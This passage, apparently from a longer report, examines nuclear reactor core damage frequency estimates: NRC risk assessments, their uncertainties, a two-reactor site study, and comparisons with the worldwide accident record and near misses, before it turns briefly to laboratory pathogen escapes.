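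At Peach Bottom, improved methods accounted for more of the change. The 1975 team had counted almost no operator actions to recover from failures, apart from restoring electrical power. The later analysts included them, and better physics calculations gave lower reactor power in accidents where the control rods fail to go in. The median estimate fell at both plants, although the old and new ranges at Surry overlap heavily. The NRC analysts concluded that the plants had probably become safer, even after allowing for the newly recognised failures.

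The two boiling water reactors in the study, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, had much lower frequencies than the other three plants. One reason is that this type usually has more systems for pumping water into the reactor, but the analysts thought the plants' electrical systems probably mattered more. Peach Bottom had four diesel generators that its reactors could share, and its maintenance programme had cut the generators' failure rate by a factor of ten. Grand Gulf had a third emergency power supply that was independent of the other two and of a different kind.

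### Current plants and new designs

Siu and colleagues later gathered estimates for 61 American reactors, which plant owners had submitted to the NRC with their applications. They range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. The median matches the 1975 figure partly by coincidence. The recent estimates are for core damage, which is somewhat more frequent than the core melt estimated in 1975, and they include fires and other hazards that Rasmussen's team treated lightly. Between the two sets of estimates, plants also improved and analysts found new ways for them to fail.

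Vendors claim far lower values for new designs. Westinghouse's figure for its AP1000 is about 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. GE Hitachi's figure for the ESBWR, which nobody has built, is about 2 in 100 million for accidents that start inside the plant at full power. Both designs use gravity and natural circulation to move cooling water, so they depend much less on pumps and diesel generators. This removes most of the blackout risk that dominated the 1990 results, so a large reduction is plausible.

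The exact values are much harder to believe. At 2 in 100 million per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one core damage accident every 500,000 years on average. Once designers have dealt with the familiar accident sequences, the remaining risk comes mostly from extreme external events, unusual shared failures and mistakes in the analysis, which engineers understand least. Assessments of new designs also lack operating records from those plants. GE Vernova's safety report for the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, presents an assessment that is only as detailed as an early stage of design allows.

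### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The published ranges cover only part of what analysts don't know. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, such as the probability that a diesel generator fails to start. Analysts give each number a range, draw a random value from every range, calculate the core damage frequency, and repeat this thousands of times. The limits they publish are usually the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

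Siu and colleagues point out that the uncertainty range for one accident sequence may span several orders of magnitude, while the range for the whole plant is significantly narrower. The plant's range is narrower because an overestimate in one sequence can offset an underestimate in another. Errors don't offset each other in this way if they have a common source. For example, an analyst who is too optimistic about tired operators will probably be too optimistic in every sequence that depends on them.

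Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations and assumptions describe the plant correctly. Analysts may disagree about how quickly a pump seal leaks when it overheats, or about how to represent common-cause failure. For earthquakes at Surry and Peach Bottom, the 1990 study used two competing sets of frequencies, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute, and published separate results for each set. Analysts can also weight competing models and combine them, but many assessments choose one model and test a few alternatives, and a range calculated from a single model leaves out this disagreement.

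Completeness uncertainty comes from sequences that the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, and a later study can measure their effect. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025), the NRC's recent assessment of a two-reactor site, gives a release frequency of 6.9 in 100,000 per year for one reactor at full power from internal failures and floods alone. Adding fires, earthquakes and high winds raises it to 16 in 100,000. An assessment without those added hazards would have missed more than half of the higher frequency, however carefully it treated its parameters.

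No calculation can measure omissions that nobody has noticed. The 1975 study had no sequence for the failure of pump seals, so its uncertainty range could not include the effect of such a failure. A published 90% range therefore means that, if the model is correct and complete, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies inside it. Readers who ignore this condition will be overconfident, especially about the lowest estimates.

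### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this concern into a calculation in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the safety of particle accelerators, but the argument applies to any very low estimate of a disaster. An analyst's figure is the probability of the accident on the assumption that the analysis is sound. The probability that a reader should use also has to include the possibility of a serious flaw:

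P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an assessment gives 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. Then

P = 0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000011

or about 1.1 in a million. This is eleven times the published figure, and 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If better engineering reduced the published figure to 1 in 100 million, the total would fall by only 8%. If independent reviewers halved the chance of a flaw, it would fall by 45%.

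Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg separate flaws in the underlying theory, in the model and in the calculation. For a reactor, these could be a mistake about how molten fuel behaves, a missing branch in an event tree or a wrong number in a data file. More detailed calculation does little to prevent the first two kinds of flaw. A second team using the same textbooks and methods is likely to repeat some of the first team's errors.

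The 1% and the 1 in 10,000 are themselves guesses, but the conclusion doesn't require precise values. If the risk under a flawed analysis is 1 in 10,000, the published 1 in 10 million accounts for most of the total risk only when the chance of a serious flaw is below about 1 in 1,000. The history of reactor assessment does not support that much confidence. Within 15 years of the Reactor Safety Study, analysts had added pump seal failures, detailed fire sequences and accidents during shutdown, and not all of these additions were minor.

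A flaw could also mean that the analysts had overestimated the risk, and cautious assumptions often have that effect. But when the estimate is already tiny, this possibility cannot offset the chance of an underestimate, because correcting an overestimate can lower the total by at most 1 in 10 million, while correcting an underestimate can raise it by a thousand times as much.

The argument has little effect on ordinary reactor figures. With the same 1% chance of a flaw and 1 in 10,000 risk if there is one, a published 5 in 100,000 becomes 5.05 in 100,000. A flaw would have to imply a much higher risk to change that figure noticeably. This simply justifies the 1990 warning about values below 1 in 100,000, because an estimate for a new design can easily be lower than the risk contributed by a possible flaw in the analysis, while an estimate for an existing plant usually is not.

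### A two-reactor site

The NRC's commissioners ordered a new full-scale assessment, the Level 3 project, in September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accidents. It covers one American site with two nearly identical pressurized water reactors, spent fuel pools, and dry storage casks. NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) announced the draft summary report, which completes the work and follows 21 earlier draft reports.

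The main results describe the site as it was in 2012. Since then, American plants have bought portable pumps and other backup equipment under a programme called FLEX, and the reference site has installed better pump seals. In a separate sensitivity case, Cooper and colleagues estimated that these changes reduced the release frequency for one reactor from 1.6 to 1.0 in 10,000 per reactor-critical-year (a year with the reactor running). Multiplying by 0.93 converts the figures to calendar years, but they still exclude accidents during shutdown. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, Anderson (2026) writes for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, that FLEX has cut the core damage frequency by about half. This is a somewhat larger reduction, but it applies to core damage rather than release.

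The most novel part of the project concerns accidents that damage both reactors. Nearly all earlier assessments treated each reactor separately. One exception was a 1983 assessment of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which considered two reactors, although the owners never built the second. The NRC had not attempted such a calculation before this project. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes how the team did it.

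The team first identified initiating events that could affect both reactors, such as earthquakes and losses of outside power. For each one, it took the cut sets that made up 95% of the core damage frequency at a single reactor. It then asked how likely the second reactor was to suffer the same failure. The answer is the coupling factor, C, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. For each cut set, the frequency of damage to both cores is

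F(both) = F(one) × s × (C + p − C × p)

where F(one) is the cut set's frequency at one reactor, s is the share of its initiating events that affect both reactors, and p is the chance that the second reactor suffers core damage through unrelated failures. Take an invented cut set with a frequency of 1 in a million. If half of its initiating events affect both reactors, C is 0.2 and p is 0.001, damage to both cores has a frequency of about 1 in 10 million. Almost all of this comes from C, so the choice of coupling factor largely determines the result.

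Few records exist of identical equipment failing at two reactors together, so the team used general values that it considered cautious. It set C at 0.2 for most common-cause failures. It used 1.0 for failures that affect very large groups of identical parts, such as those in the service water system, which carries heat away from other equipment. It also used 1.0 for some operator actions, such as restoring outside power, and for most earthquake damage, because it assumed an earthquake would break the same things at both reactors.

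With these factors, both cores would suffer damage about 13 times per million reactor-critical-years, compared with 125 times for a single reactor. The next table groups the team's results by initiating event, and its last column gives the frequency of damage to both cores divided by the frequency of the initiating event.

| Initiating event affecting both reactors | Events per reactor-critical-year | Damage to both cores, per million reactor-critical-years | Share of total | Chance that one such event damages both cores |
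|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earthquake | 0.0019 | 6.9 | 53% | 1 in 280 |
| Loss of service water | 0.000035 | 3.2 | 25% | 1 in 11 |
| Loss of outside power | 0.0115 | 1.8 | 14% | 1 in 6,300 |
| High wind | 0.0089 | 0.8 | 6% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Fire | 0.052 | 0.3 | 2% | 1 in 170,000 |
| All | 0.075 | 13.0 | 100% | 1 in 5,700 |

If one of these reactors suffers core damage, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the other does too. Treating the reactors as independent and squaring the single-reactor frequency would give about 0.016 per million for damage to both in the same year, roughly 800 times too low. Adding the two single-reactor frequencies overestimates how often at least one core is damaged, because it counts each double accident twice. Subtracting the double accidents once gives 125 + 125 − 13, or 237 per million.

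The proportion averages one in ten but varies widely with the cause of the accident. For losses of outside power, damage to both cores is less than 5% as frequent as damage to one. For the strongest earthquakes in the model, the proportion is 90 to 100%, so the second reactor's safe, independent operation on ordinary days is no guide to how it would fare. These high values result partly from the assumption that both reactors suffer the same earthquake damage. Cooper and Kuritzky acknowledge that this assumption is cautious but report that early calculations suggested it did not raise the results very much.

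Simultaneous accidents at neighbouring reactors also need the same people and equipment. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses one severe earthquake that damages both reactors and drains water from the spent fuel pools. Workers would have about 10 hours to refill the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the containments. Both tasks would need some of the same portable pumps, water tanks and staff. In the worst combination of releases, the pools, which an assessment of the reactors alone would leave out, would account for about 70% of the total radiation dose to people within 50 miles. The estimated frequency is about 3 in 100 million per year, but it covers only a few of the possible combinations because there are too many to calculate in full.

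Anderson argues that the project gives no reason to require multi-reactor assessments at existing plants, and that regulators should first show that the safety benefit would justify the cost. The results from this site partly support her, since double accidents add little to the frequency of core damage. But Cooper and colleagues found that the site's two reactors share very little equipment. At Surry, a connection lets one reactor draw cooling water from the other. Such a connection lowers the risk when only one reactor is in trouble, but it may fail when both are. The overlap at a site like that could be well above one in ten, so the reference site's result cannot replace a separate calculation.

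## Checking the calculations against real reactor accidents

The world's power reactors have had several core damage accidents, so analysts can compare the calculated frequencies with the actual record. After the Fukushima accidents, some researchers made this comparison and published rates up to 40 times the typical estimate for an American plant. Critics took the gap as evidence that risk assessments were unrealistic. In 2013 George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, responded by starting the project that produced the guide by Siu and colleagues.

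### Accidents divided by reactor-years

The usual estimate from experience is

rate = N / T

where N is the number of accidents and T is the number of reactor-years in which they happened. T comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Its total stood at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026, when 415 reactors were operating, so it grows by a little over 400 a year. The agency publishes no complete list of core damage accidents, which leaves each analyst to decide on N.

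Siu and colleagues compare estimates by Thomas Cochran (2011 and 2012), Gallucci (2012), Kaiser (2012) and Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012). The next table adds Raju's count and two others. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) puts the rate at one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses a longer list that includes experimental reactors.

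| Estimate | Accidents counted | Fukushima counts as | Reactor-years | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cochran 2011, all power reactors | Sodium Reactor Experiment, Fermi 1, Chapelcross, Saint-Laurent (two), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald, Fukushima | 3 | 14,400 | 8 |
| Cochran 2011, boiling water reactors with Mark I or II containments | Fukushima | 3 | 1,900 | 20 |
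| Cochran 2012 | Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 15,400 | 4 |
| Gallucci, coastal sites worldwide | Saint-Laurent (1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, and American near misses | 3 | 14,000 in all | 3 |
| Gallucci, inland American sites | Same data | 3 | 14,000 in all | 1 |
| Kaiser | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 1 | not stated | 2 |
| Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence | Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 14,500 | 2 |
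| Rose and Sweeting | Chapelcross, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 1 | 14,766 | 2.7 |
| Raju | Saint-Laurent (two), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald, Fukushima | 3 | 15,247 | 5.2 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | Cochran's 2011 list and an experimental reactor in Idaho | 1 | about 15,000 | 6.7 |

The estimates for all the world's reactors use nearly the same T, so most of the difference between them comes from N. The highest figure, 20 per 10,000, comes from Cochran, who counted only boiling water reactors with similar containments and divided the three damaged at Fukushima by the group's combined years of operation. Such reactors may well share a weakness, but an analyst who defines a narrow group to fit an accident that has already happened will always get a high rate.

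Even when everyone agrees on N, chance leaves the accident rate very uncertain. Rose and Sweeting's *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018) gives a 95% interval of 1.09 to 10.24 expected accidents when four are observed. If the expected number were 1.09, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or more accidents, and if it were 10.24, there would be the same chance of four or fewer. Dividing by 14,766 reactor-years gives a range from one accident in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442. The American plant estimate of 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000, is just below that range. It is just inside Kaiser's interval, which starts at 4.4 in 100,000, because Kaiser counted one accident fewer.

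Multiplying N/T by a future number of reactor-years gives an expected number of accidents, which people sometimes mistake for a probability. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque criticise a French newspaper article from June 2011 for this mistake. Its writers divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied by 30 years and 143 European reactors. They got 1.22 and called an accident in Europe a certainty. With the same rate, the Poisson formula gives a probability of about 70% for Europe and about 39% for France's 58 reactors. The article had claimed nearly 50% for France.

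### Which accidents belong in the count

Raju's list and Rose and Sweeting's list share only three accidents. Raju also includes two fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France and an accident at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting, who worked from a newspaper's list and one by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, leave out those three but include a 1967 fuel melt at Chapelcross in Scotland, which Raju omits.

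These smaller accidents damaged very little fuel. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) covers about 900 events, compiled from more than a thousand documents and reviewed by a nuclear engineer. At Saint-Laurent, 50 kilograms of fuel out of more than 100 tonnes melted in 1969, and one fuel channel out of more than a thousand melted in 1980. At Greifswald in 1989, between 10 and 30 fuel elements overheated without melting, although Raju lists this as a partial core meltdown. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count only five damaged cores at commercial plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

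The shorter list fits a core damage frequency better. The NRC's definition requires damage to enough of the core to affect public health if radioactive material escaped, and losing a two-thousandth of the fuel hardly qualifies. Leaving out experimental reactors is also reasonable, provided their operating time is also subtracted from T. The IAEA's database includes some demonstration reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan and Lucens in Switzerland, but they ran so briefly that removing them would barely change T.

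Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three reactors contributes its own years to T. Rose and Sweeting count it as one because a single tsunami caused all three. Raju's rule gives the right average number of damaged cores per reactor-year. But the Poisson formula assumes independent events, and these three were not independent, so an analyst who wants an interval or a test should count Fukushima once.

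### Raju's test of the vendors' figures

Raju uses the accident record to ask how likely it is that the true rate of core damage is as low as reactor vendors claim. The vendors claim core damage frequencies of 7.08 per 10 million reactor-years for the French EPR, 5.09 per 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 per 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years and eight core damage accidents, or six if the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one.

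Raju uses Bayesian updating, as plant assessments do for component failures. He starts with a flat prior, which gives every possible rate the same weight, and updates it with the Poisson probability of exactly n accidents in T reactor-years. The probability that the true rate lies below a claimed value λ₀ is then

P(rate < λ₀) = 1 − exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mⁿ/n!)

where m = λ₀ × T is the number of accidents the claim predicts. When m is tiny, this is close to mⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!, so each additional accident makes the result much smaller. For the AP1000, m is 0.0078. With six accidents the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and with eight it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵.

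Raju rightly warns against taking the exact powers of ten seriously. A flat prior gives the range from zero to 1 in a million the same weight as the range from 100 to 101 in a million, so it is heavily biased against very low rates. The list of accidents is also too long, for the reasons above. But neither objection makes the low figure a plausible description of past reactors. Even with only three accidents, the formula gives about 1.5 in 10 billion.

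The obvious objection is that the vendors' figures are for new designs, and none of the accidents happened in one. Chernobyl had a Soviet reactor type that Western countries never built, and the Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled. The AP1000's rate could be low however many accidents happened in reactors without its passive cooling.

Raju replies with a model in which the rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience:

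λ(t) = λᵢ × exp(−γt)

Here t is the total number of reactor-years so far, λᵢ is the rate at the start and γ is the speed of improvement. He assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. The probability that today's rate is as low as the AP1000 claim rises to about 1 in a trillion with Fukushima counted once, which is still negligible. (Raju's tables date Three Mile Island to 1977 and, in this model, Chernobyl to 1984, instead of 1979 and 1986. The errors slightly favour the vendors, because earlier accidents imply faster improvement.)

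The limit of 50 determines much of this result before any data are included. The AP1000 figure is about a thousand times lower than Raju's observed rate of 5.2 in 10,000, and the limit nearly rules out an improvement that large. The model also assumes gradual improvement across the whole fleet, while Westinghouse claims a sudden improvement from a different design. Raju's calculation shows that the reactors built so far did not have rates near 1 in a million, but it cannot show the same for reactors that work differently.

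Vendors' past claims are more relevant to that question. In 1966, General Electric claimed that the chance of a catastrophic accident was one in a million per year. By 2011, boiling water reactors with the Mark I and II containments it designed had run for about 1,900 reactor-years. At the claimed rate, the chance of at least one catastrophic accident in that time was about 0.2%, yet the Fukushima accident happened. This is one case, picked because it failed, and licensees had built some of those reactors, but it should still make a buyer cautious about the next such figure.

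Raju also infers from suppliers' behaviour that they don't believe their own figures. Indian law limits total compensation for a nuclear accident to about 25 billion rupees. At the frequency claimed for Kudankulam, fair insurance against the whole amount would cost 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, yet foreign suppliers refused to accept liability. Raju acknowledges that a supplier might also fear that a later government would ignore the limit after a disaster costing $200 billion, but he argues that even this would be cheap to insure if the figures were true.

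### Testing the ordinary plant estimate

A fairer test of the method uses the typical value for existing American plants, 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Over the 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, this rate predicts

0.00005 × 15,247 = 0.76 accidents

The Poisson formula then gives a 47% chance of no accident, 36% of one and 14% of two. The chance of three or more accidents is about 4%, and of six or more about 0.014%. The next table shows these results and repeats the calculation with the IAEA's total for January 2026, because no commercial reactor has had a core damage accident since Fukushima.

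| Accidents counted, with Fukushima as one | Number | Rate to January 2026 | Probability of at least this many by end of 2012 | Probability of at least this many by January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,850 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Rose and Sweeting's list | 4 | 1 in 5,140 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Raju's list | 6 | 1 in 3,430 | 0.00014 | 0.0007 |

The ordinary estimate fits Raju's list of accidents very poorly. If we count only the three large accidents, the 2012 result is on the edge of statistical significance, and adding the later record makes it no longer significant. The choice of list changes the 2012 probability by a factor of 300, so whether the record refutes risk assessment depends largely on whether we count Saint-Laurent and Greifswald. The shorter list is right under the definition of core damage that the assessments use, and it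 provides at most suggestive evidence against 5 in 100,000. That evidence is slightly stronger than the table shows, because some accidents damage several cores, which makes the expected number of accidents slightly lower than the expected number of damaged cores.

The result also depends on the rate being tested. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared three to five core damage events with the one or so expected at a more cautious rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the probability of three or more accidents by the end of 2012 is about 20%, which is unremarkable, but the probability of six or more is only 0.5%.

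Sornette, Maillart and Kröger found a much larger gap for events costing more than a billion dollars. They thought the assessments understated the frequency of these events by a factor of about 100. But an event can cost that much without damaging a core. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate that the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which did no core damage, cost $12.6 billion to $16.1 billion, mostly in lost electricity. An estimate of core damage frequency does not cover such losses, so they are not evidence against it, but a company or government that has to pay for them would want an estimate that includes them.

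Many of these comparisons are biased because researchers tend to calculate N/T just after an accident, when the record looks worst. Kaiser's estimates for 1979, 1986 and 2011 are all similar, but each of those years had a major accident. The years since 2012 are a better test because the estimates came first. The IAEA's total has grown by about 5,300 reactor-years since Raju's cut-off. Rose and Sweeting's rate predicts 1.4 accidents in that time and gives a 24% chance of none. Cochran's rate of 8 in 10,000 predicts 4.2 and gives only a 1.4% chance of none, so it is almost certainly too high for the current fleet. The plant estimate of 5 in 100,000 gives a 77% chance of none, about three times the chance under Rose and Sweeting's rate, so the lack of accidents modestly favours the plant estimate.

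### Are the reactors exchangeable?

Siu and colleagues reject N/T as a basis for regulation because it treats reactors as exchangeable, pooling units from different places and periods as if they carried the same risk. Reactors differ in their cooling systems, the number and position of their generators, their operating rules and their site hazards. Among American boiling water reactors alone, assessed core damage frequencies range from about 4 in a million to 80 in a million. Owners and regulators have also changed plants after accidents and in response to risk assessments. When a member of the public argued that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should use the worldwide accident rate in its application for a longer licence, NRC staff rejected the argument for these reasons.

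The objection is sound for a decision about one plant. Davis-Besse's owner cannot use an average over all the world's reactors to decide whether to buy another pump. But the objection is a much weaker defence of the calculated frequencies in general, because testing them does not require identical reactors. If every reactor had its own assessed rate for every year, the expected number of accidents would be the sum of those rates, and the Poisson formula would still apply to the total. The test fails in practice because many of the older reactors, including the Soviet ones, had no such assessment when they were running. A critic has to use modern American values for them, which nobody ever claimed were valid for Chernobyl.

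Differences between reactors could explain the gap only if the missing rates were high enough. Three accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is an average of about 2 in 10,000 per reactor-year, four times the modern American value. A world average that high is believable over a period starting in the 1950s, because American assessments from the mid-1990s still averaged about 1 in 10,000. The average of 5 in 10,000 implied by Raju's count of damaged cores would be harder to explain.

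Restricting the record to more similar reactors soon makes it too short. American light water reactors had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues calculate a rate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 5% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance that it is above 8 in 10,000. The ordinary plant estimate is well within that range. Under that estimate, the chance of at least one accident over the period was 17%, so the American record by itself neither confirms nor contradicts the estimate.

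A clean national record provides even less evidence about the accident rate. Officials in India described the country's safety record as impeccable, but Raju points out that 394 reactor-years without a major accident would be likely even at a rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years. With a flat prior, the Indian record alone gives only about 33% confidence that the rate is lower than that.

Raju also shows how to use foreign experience without assuming that all reactors are equally safe. If an analyst believes that French reactors are twice as safe as the rest, each reactor-year elsewhere counts as two French ones. France's own 1,874 reactor-years and the 13,373 elsewhere then add up to 28,620 French-equivalent years, in which Raju counts five large releases. The factor of two is only an illustration, but stating it shows readers how much safer French reactors would have to be to support a given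 claim. An analyst could estimate the actual factor from smaller incidents if countries reported them consistently.

The recorded accident rate is not the same in every country. Of the incidents and accidents that Rose and Sweeting took from Sovacool's list, 54 happened in the United States, more than three times as many as the rate elsewhere would predict. The other countries' counts are consistent with all of them having the same rate, but most had two events or fewer, too few to reveal a difference. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or American sources reported more of them.

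Siu and colleagues concede that the worldwide figures have some value. A large gap between them and the calculated frequencies, together with knowledge of what caused the accidents, should prompt assessors to examine their usual modelling practices. If assessors excluded each past accident because plants have since corrected its cause, the rate would always be zero and the comparison would be useless. Plants corrected many specific weaknesses after Three Mile Island, but the next accident had a different cause.

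### Have reactors become safer?

If the accident rate has fallen, dividing all past accidents by all past reactor-years overstates today's risk. Too few core melts have occurred to measure such a change well, so researchers have also used smaller events.

Rose and Sweeting tested whether the rate fell as total operating experience grew. They found no sign of learning in the 16 incidents and accidents at power plants in the newspaper's list. The rate stayed near 1 per 1,000 reactor-years, and chance could easily explain the slight downward slope. In Sovacool's longer list, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 per 1,000 in 2010. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of a trend at least this clear would have been only about 3%. Still, this 2.5-fold improvement looks small given that total experience grew 150-fold over the same period.

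Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, collected 184 events and analysed those that caused more than $20 million in damage. They found that the rate of these events fell substantially after Chernobyl and has stayed roughly constant since. Their longer paper, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), estimates the rate at 3.4 per 1,000 reactor-years between 1990 and 2011, with a standard error of 0.8. Rose and Sweeting have a similar figure for 2010, but their fitted curve falls by about 40% between 1989 and 2011, while Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette see little change over that period.

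The disagreement matters for forecasts because the rate would keep falling if the decline is steady, but not if it dropped once after Chernobyl. The data cannot settle it because both teams rely on public reports, which have probably become more complete over time, and more complete reporting would hide some of any real improvement. The teams also model time differently, and Rose and Sweeting's smooth curve cannot show a sudden drop.

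Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found that moderate to large events became less common after Three Mile Island. But the losses are so uneven that Fukushima cost more than all the other events together, so halving the number of small events would do little to reduce the total loss unless the largest accidents also became rarer. Wheatley and his colleagues estimated at least a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Chernobyl within 30 to 60 years, and of another Fukushima within 65 to 150 years. The standard error of these estimates is about 50%.

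Escobar Rangel and Lévêque studied core melts directly and compared four statistical models, counting Fukushima as one accident. The next table shows each model's estimate before and after Fukushima.

| Model | Core melts per million reactor-years, 2010 | Core melts per million reactor-years, 2011 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant rate | 618 | 667 | 8% |
| Constant rate, starting from a 1990 American assessment | 407 | 439 | 8% |
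| Steady decline over time | 9.7 | 32 | 3.3-fold |
| Changing rate that gives recent years more weight | 44 | 1,950 | 44-fold |

The same ten accidents give a rate of 667 per million reactor-years if the rate never changed and 32 per million if it declined steadily. The lower figure is below the ordinary plant estimate of 50. The data show a clear decline of about 11% a year, but five of the ten accidents happened before 1970, several of them in experimental or demonstration reactors. Excluding these early accidents lowers the historical rate but also removes much of the evidence of improvement. Of the three large accidents, two came in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the 16,600 since, which suggests improvement but could easily be chance.

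The model with a changing rate updates its estimate each year, keeping about 81% of the weight of past experience from one year to the next, so an accident ten years ago counts about 13% as much as a new one. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that this suits an industry in which the same reactors run for decades and lessons take years to spread. They reject a constant rate with great confidence, but the model has no separate term for steady improvement, so a gradual decline in the accident rate could lead to the same result.

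Their abstract reports a tenfold increase in risk from Fukushima, but their results show a 44-fold increase. The new rate is one accident in about 510 reactor-years, which is little more than one year of the world's operation, so it rests almost entirely on 2011. If that rate had persisted, we would have expected about ten more core melts by January 2026. The model allows the rate to fall again in years without accidents, so the record since 2011 does not refute it. But an estimate that changes this much after one accident is a poor guide to risk over a period as long as a reactor's lifetime.

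New designs can account for only part of any improvement, because much of the fleet is old. According to the IAEA's *Age Distribution*, about half of the reactors in operation are at least 40 years old. Their owners have added equipment and changed procedures, but the basic designs date from the period when most of the accidents happened.

### Adding near misses to the record

A precursor is an event in which some safeguards failed but no accident happened. Precursors are far more common than accidents, so they can show changes in risk much sooner. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues judged that 430 events in their database brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage than it is in normal operation.

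Simply counting them would give a loose valve the same weight as a fire that disabled most of a plant's cooling. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme therefore calculates how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. Analysts take the plant's risk model, set the failed equipment to "failed", and work out the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The result is the conditional core damage probability. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the exposure gives an estimate of the core damage frequency:

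rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has three precursors in 2,000 reactor-years, with conditional probabilities of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. These add up to 0.026 expected accidents, or 1.3 core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. An N/T estimate for the same fleet would be zero. Gallucci used the American programme's probabilities in this way, together with six actual accidents, which let him give separate estimates for inland and coastal sites.

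The method takes the frequency of the precursor from operating records, but it still relies on a risk assessment for the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. If that assessment ignores a shared cause of failure, both its own estimate and the precursor estimate will be too low.

Precursors can also show what the models leave out. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the plants' own risk assessments. This is one of the few direct measurements of completeness uncertainty. The share of risk missed could be higher or lower than 30%, because the missing events may have been more or less dangerous than the others. But assessments that omitted so many near misses probably left out some accidents as well. In the same database, about a quarter of the events that mattered for core damage happened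 while the reactor was starting up, shutting down or already cold, conditions that early assessments did not cover.

Some precursors closely resembled later disasters, but a precursor lowers the accident rate only if operators elsewhere hear about it and act on it. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, as one did at Three Mile Island two years later. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad, of the same type as Chernobyl's, damaged its fuel and released radioactivity for a month, and the authorities did not warn people in the area. A storm partly flooded the French plant at Blayais in 1999 and cut off some of its power. France improved its flood defences afterwards, but the warning did not prevent the accident at Fukushima.

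The public record makes it difficult to account for how close near misses came to disaster. The international scale for nuclear events runs from 0 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below, but a near miss can be rated no higher than 3. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues calculate that an event with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a level 7 disaster should be rated 6. The 2011 tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daini plant, about 10 kilometres from Dai-ichi, and its four reactors escaped core damage partly because one outside power line survived. In an N/T estimate, they are just four more reactors without an accident. A conditional probability would show how close they came to one, but as of 2018 only the United States had published the results of such analyses.

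## Estimating pathogen escapes per laboratory-year from infection reports

Nuclear engineers can at least divide core damage accidents by a known number of reactor-years. Biosafety analysts have no agreed case of a pandemic that began in a laboratory, so they start from a more common event, the infection of a laboratory worker, and multiply its rate by the chance of each later step:

deaths per laboratory-year = infections per laboratory-year × P(spread) × P(pandemic) × deaths in a pandemic

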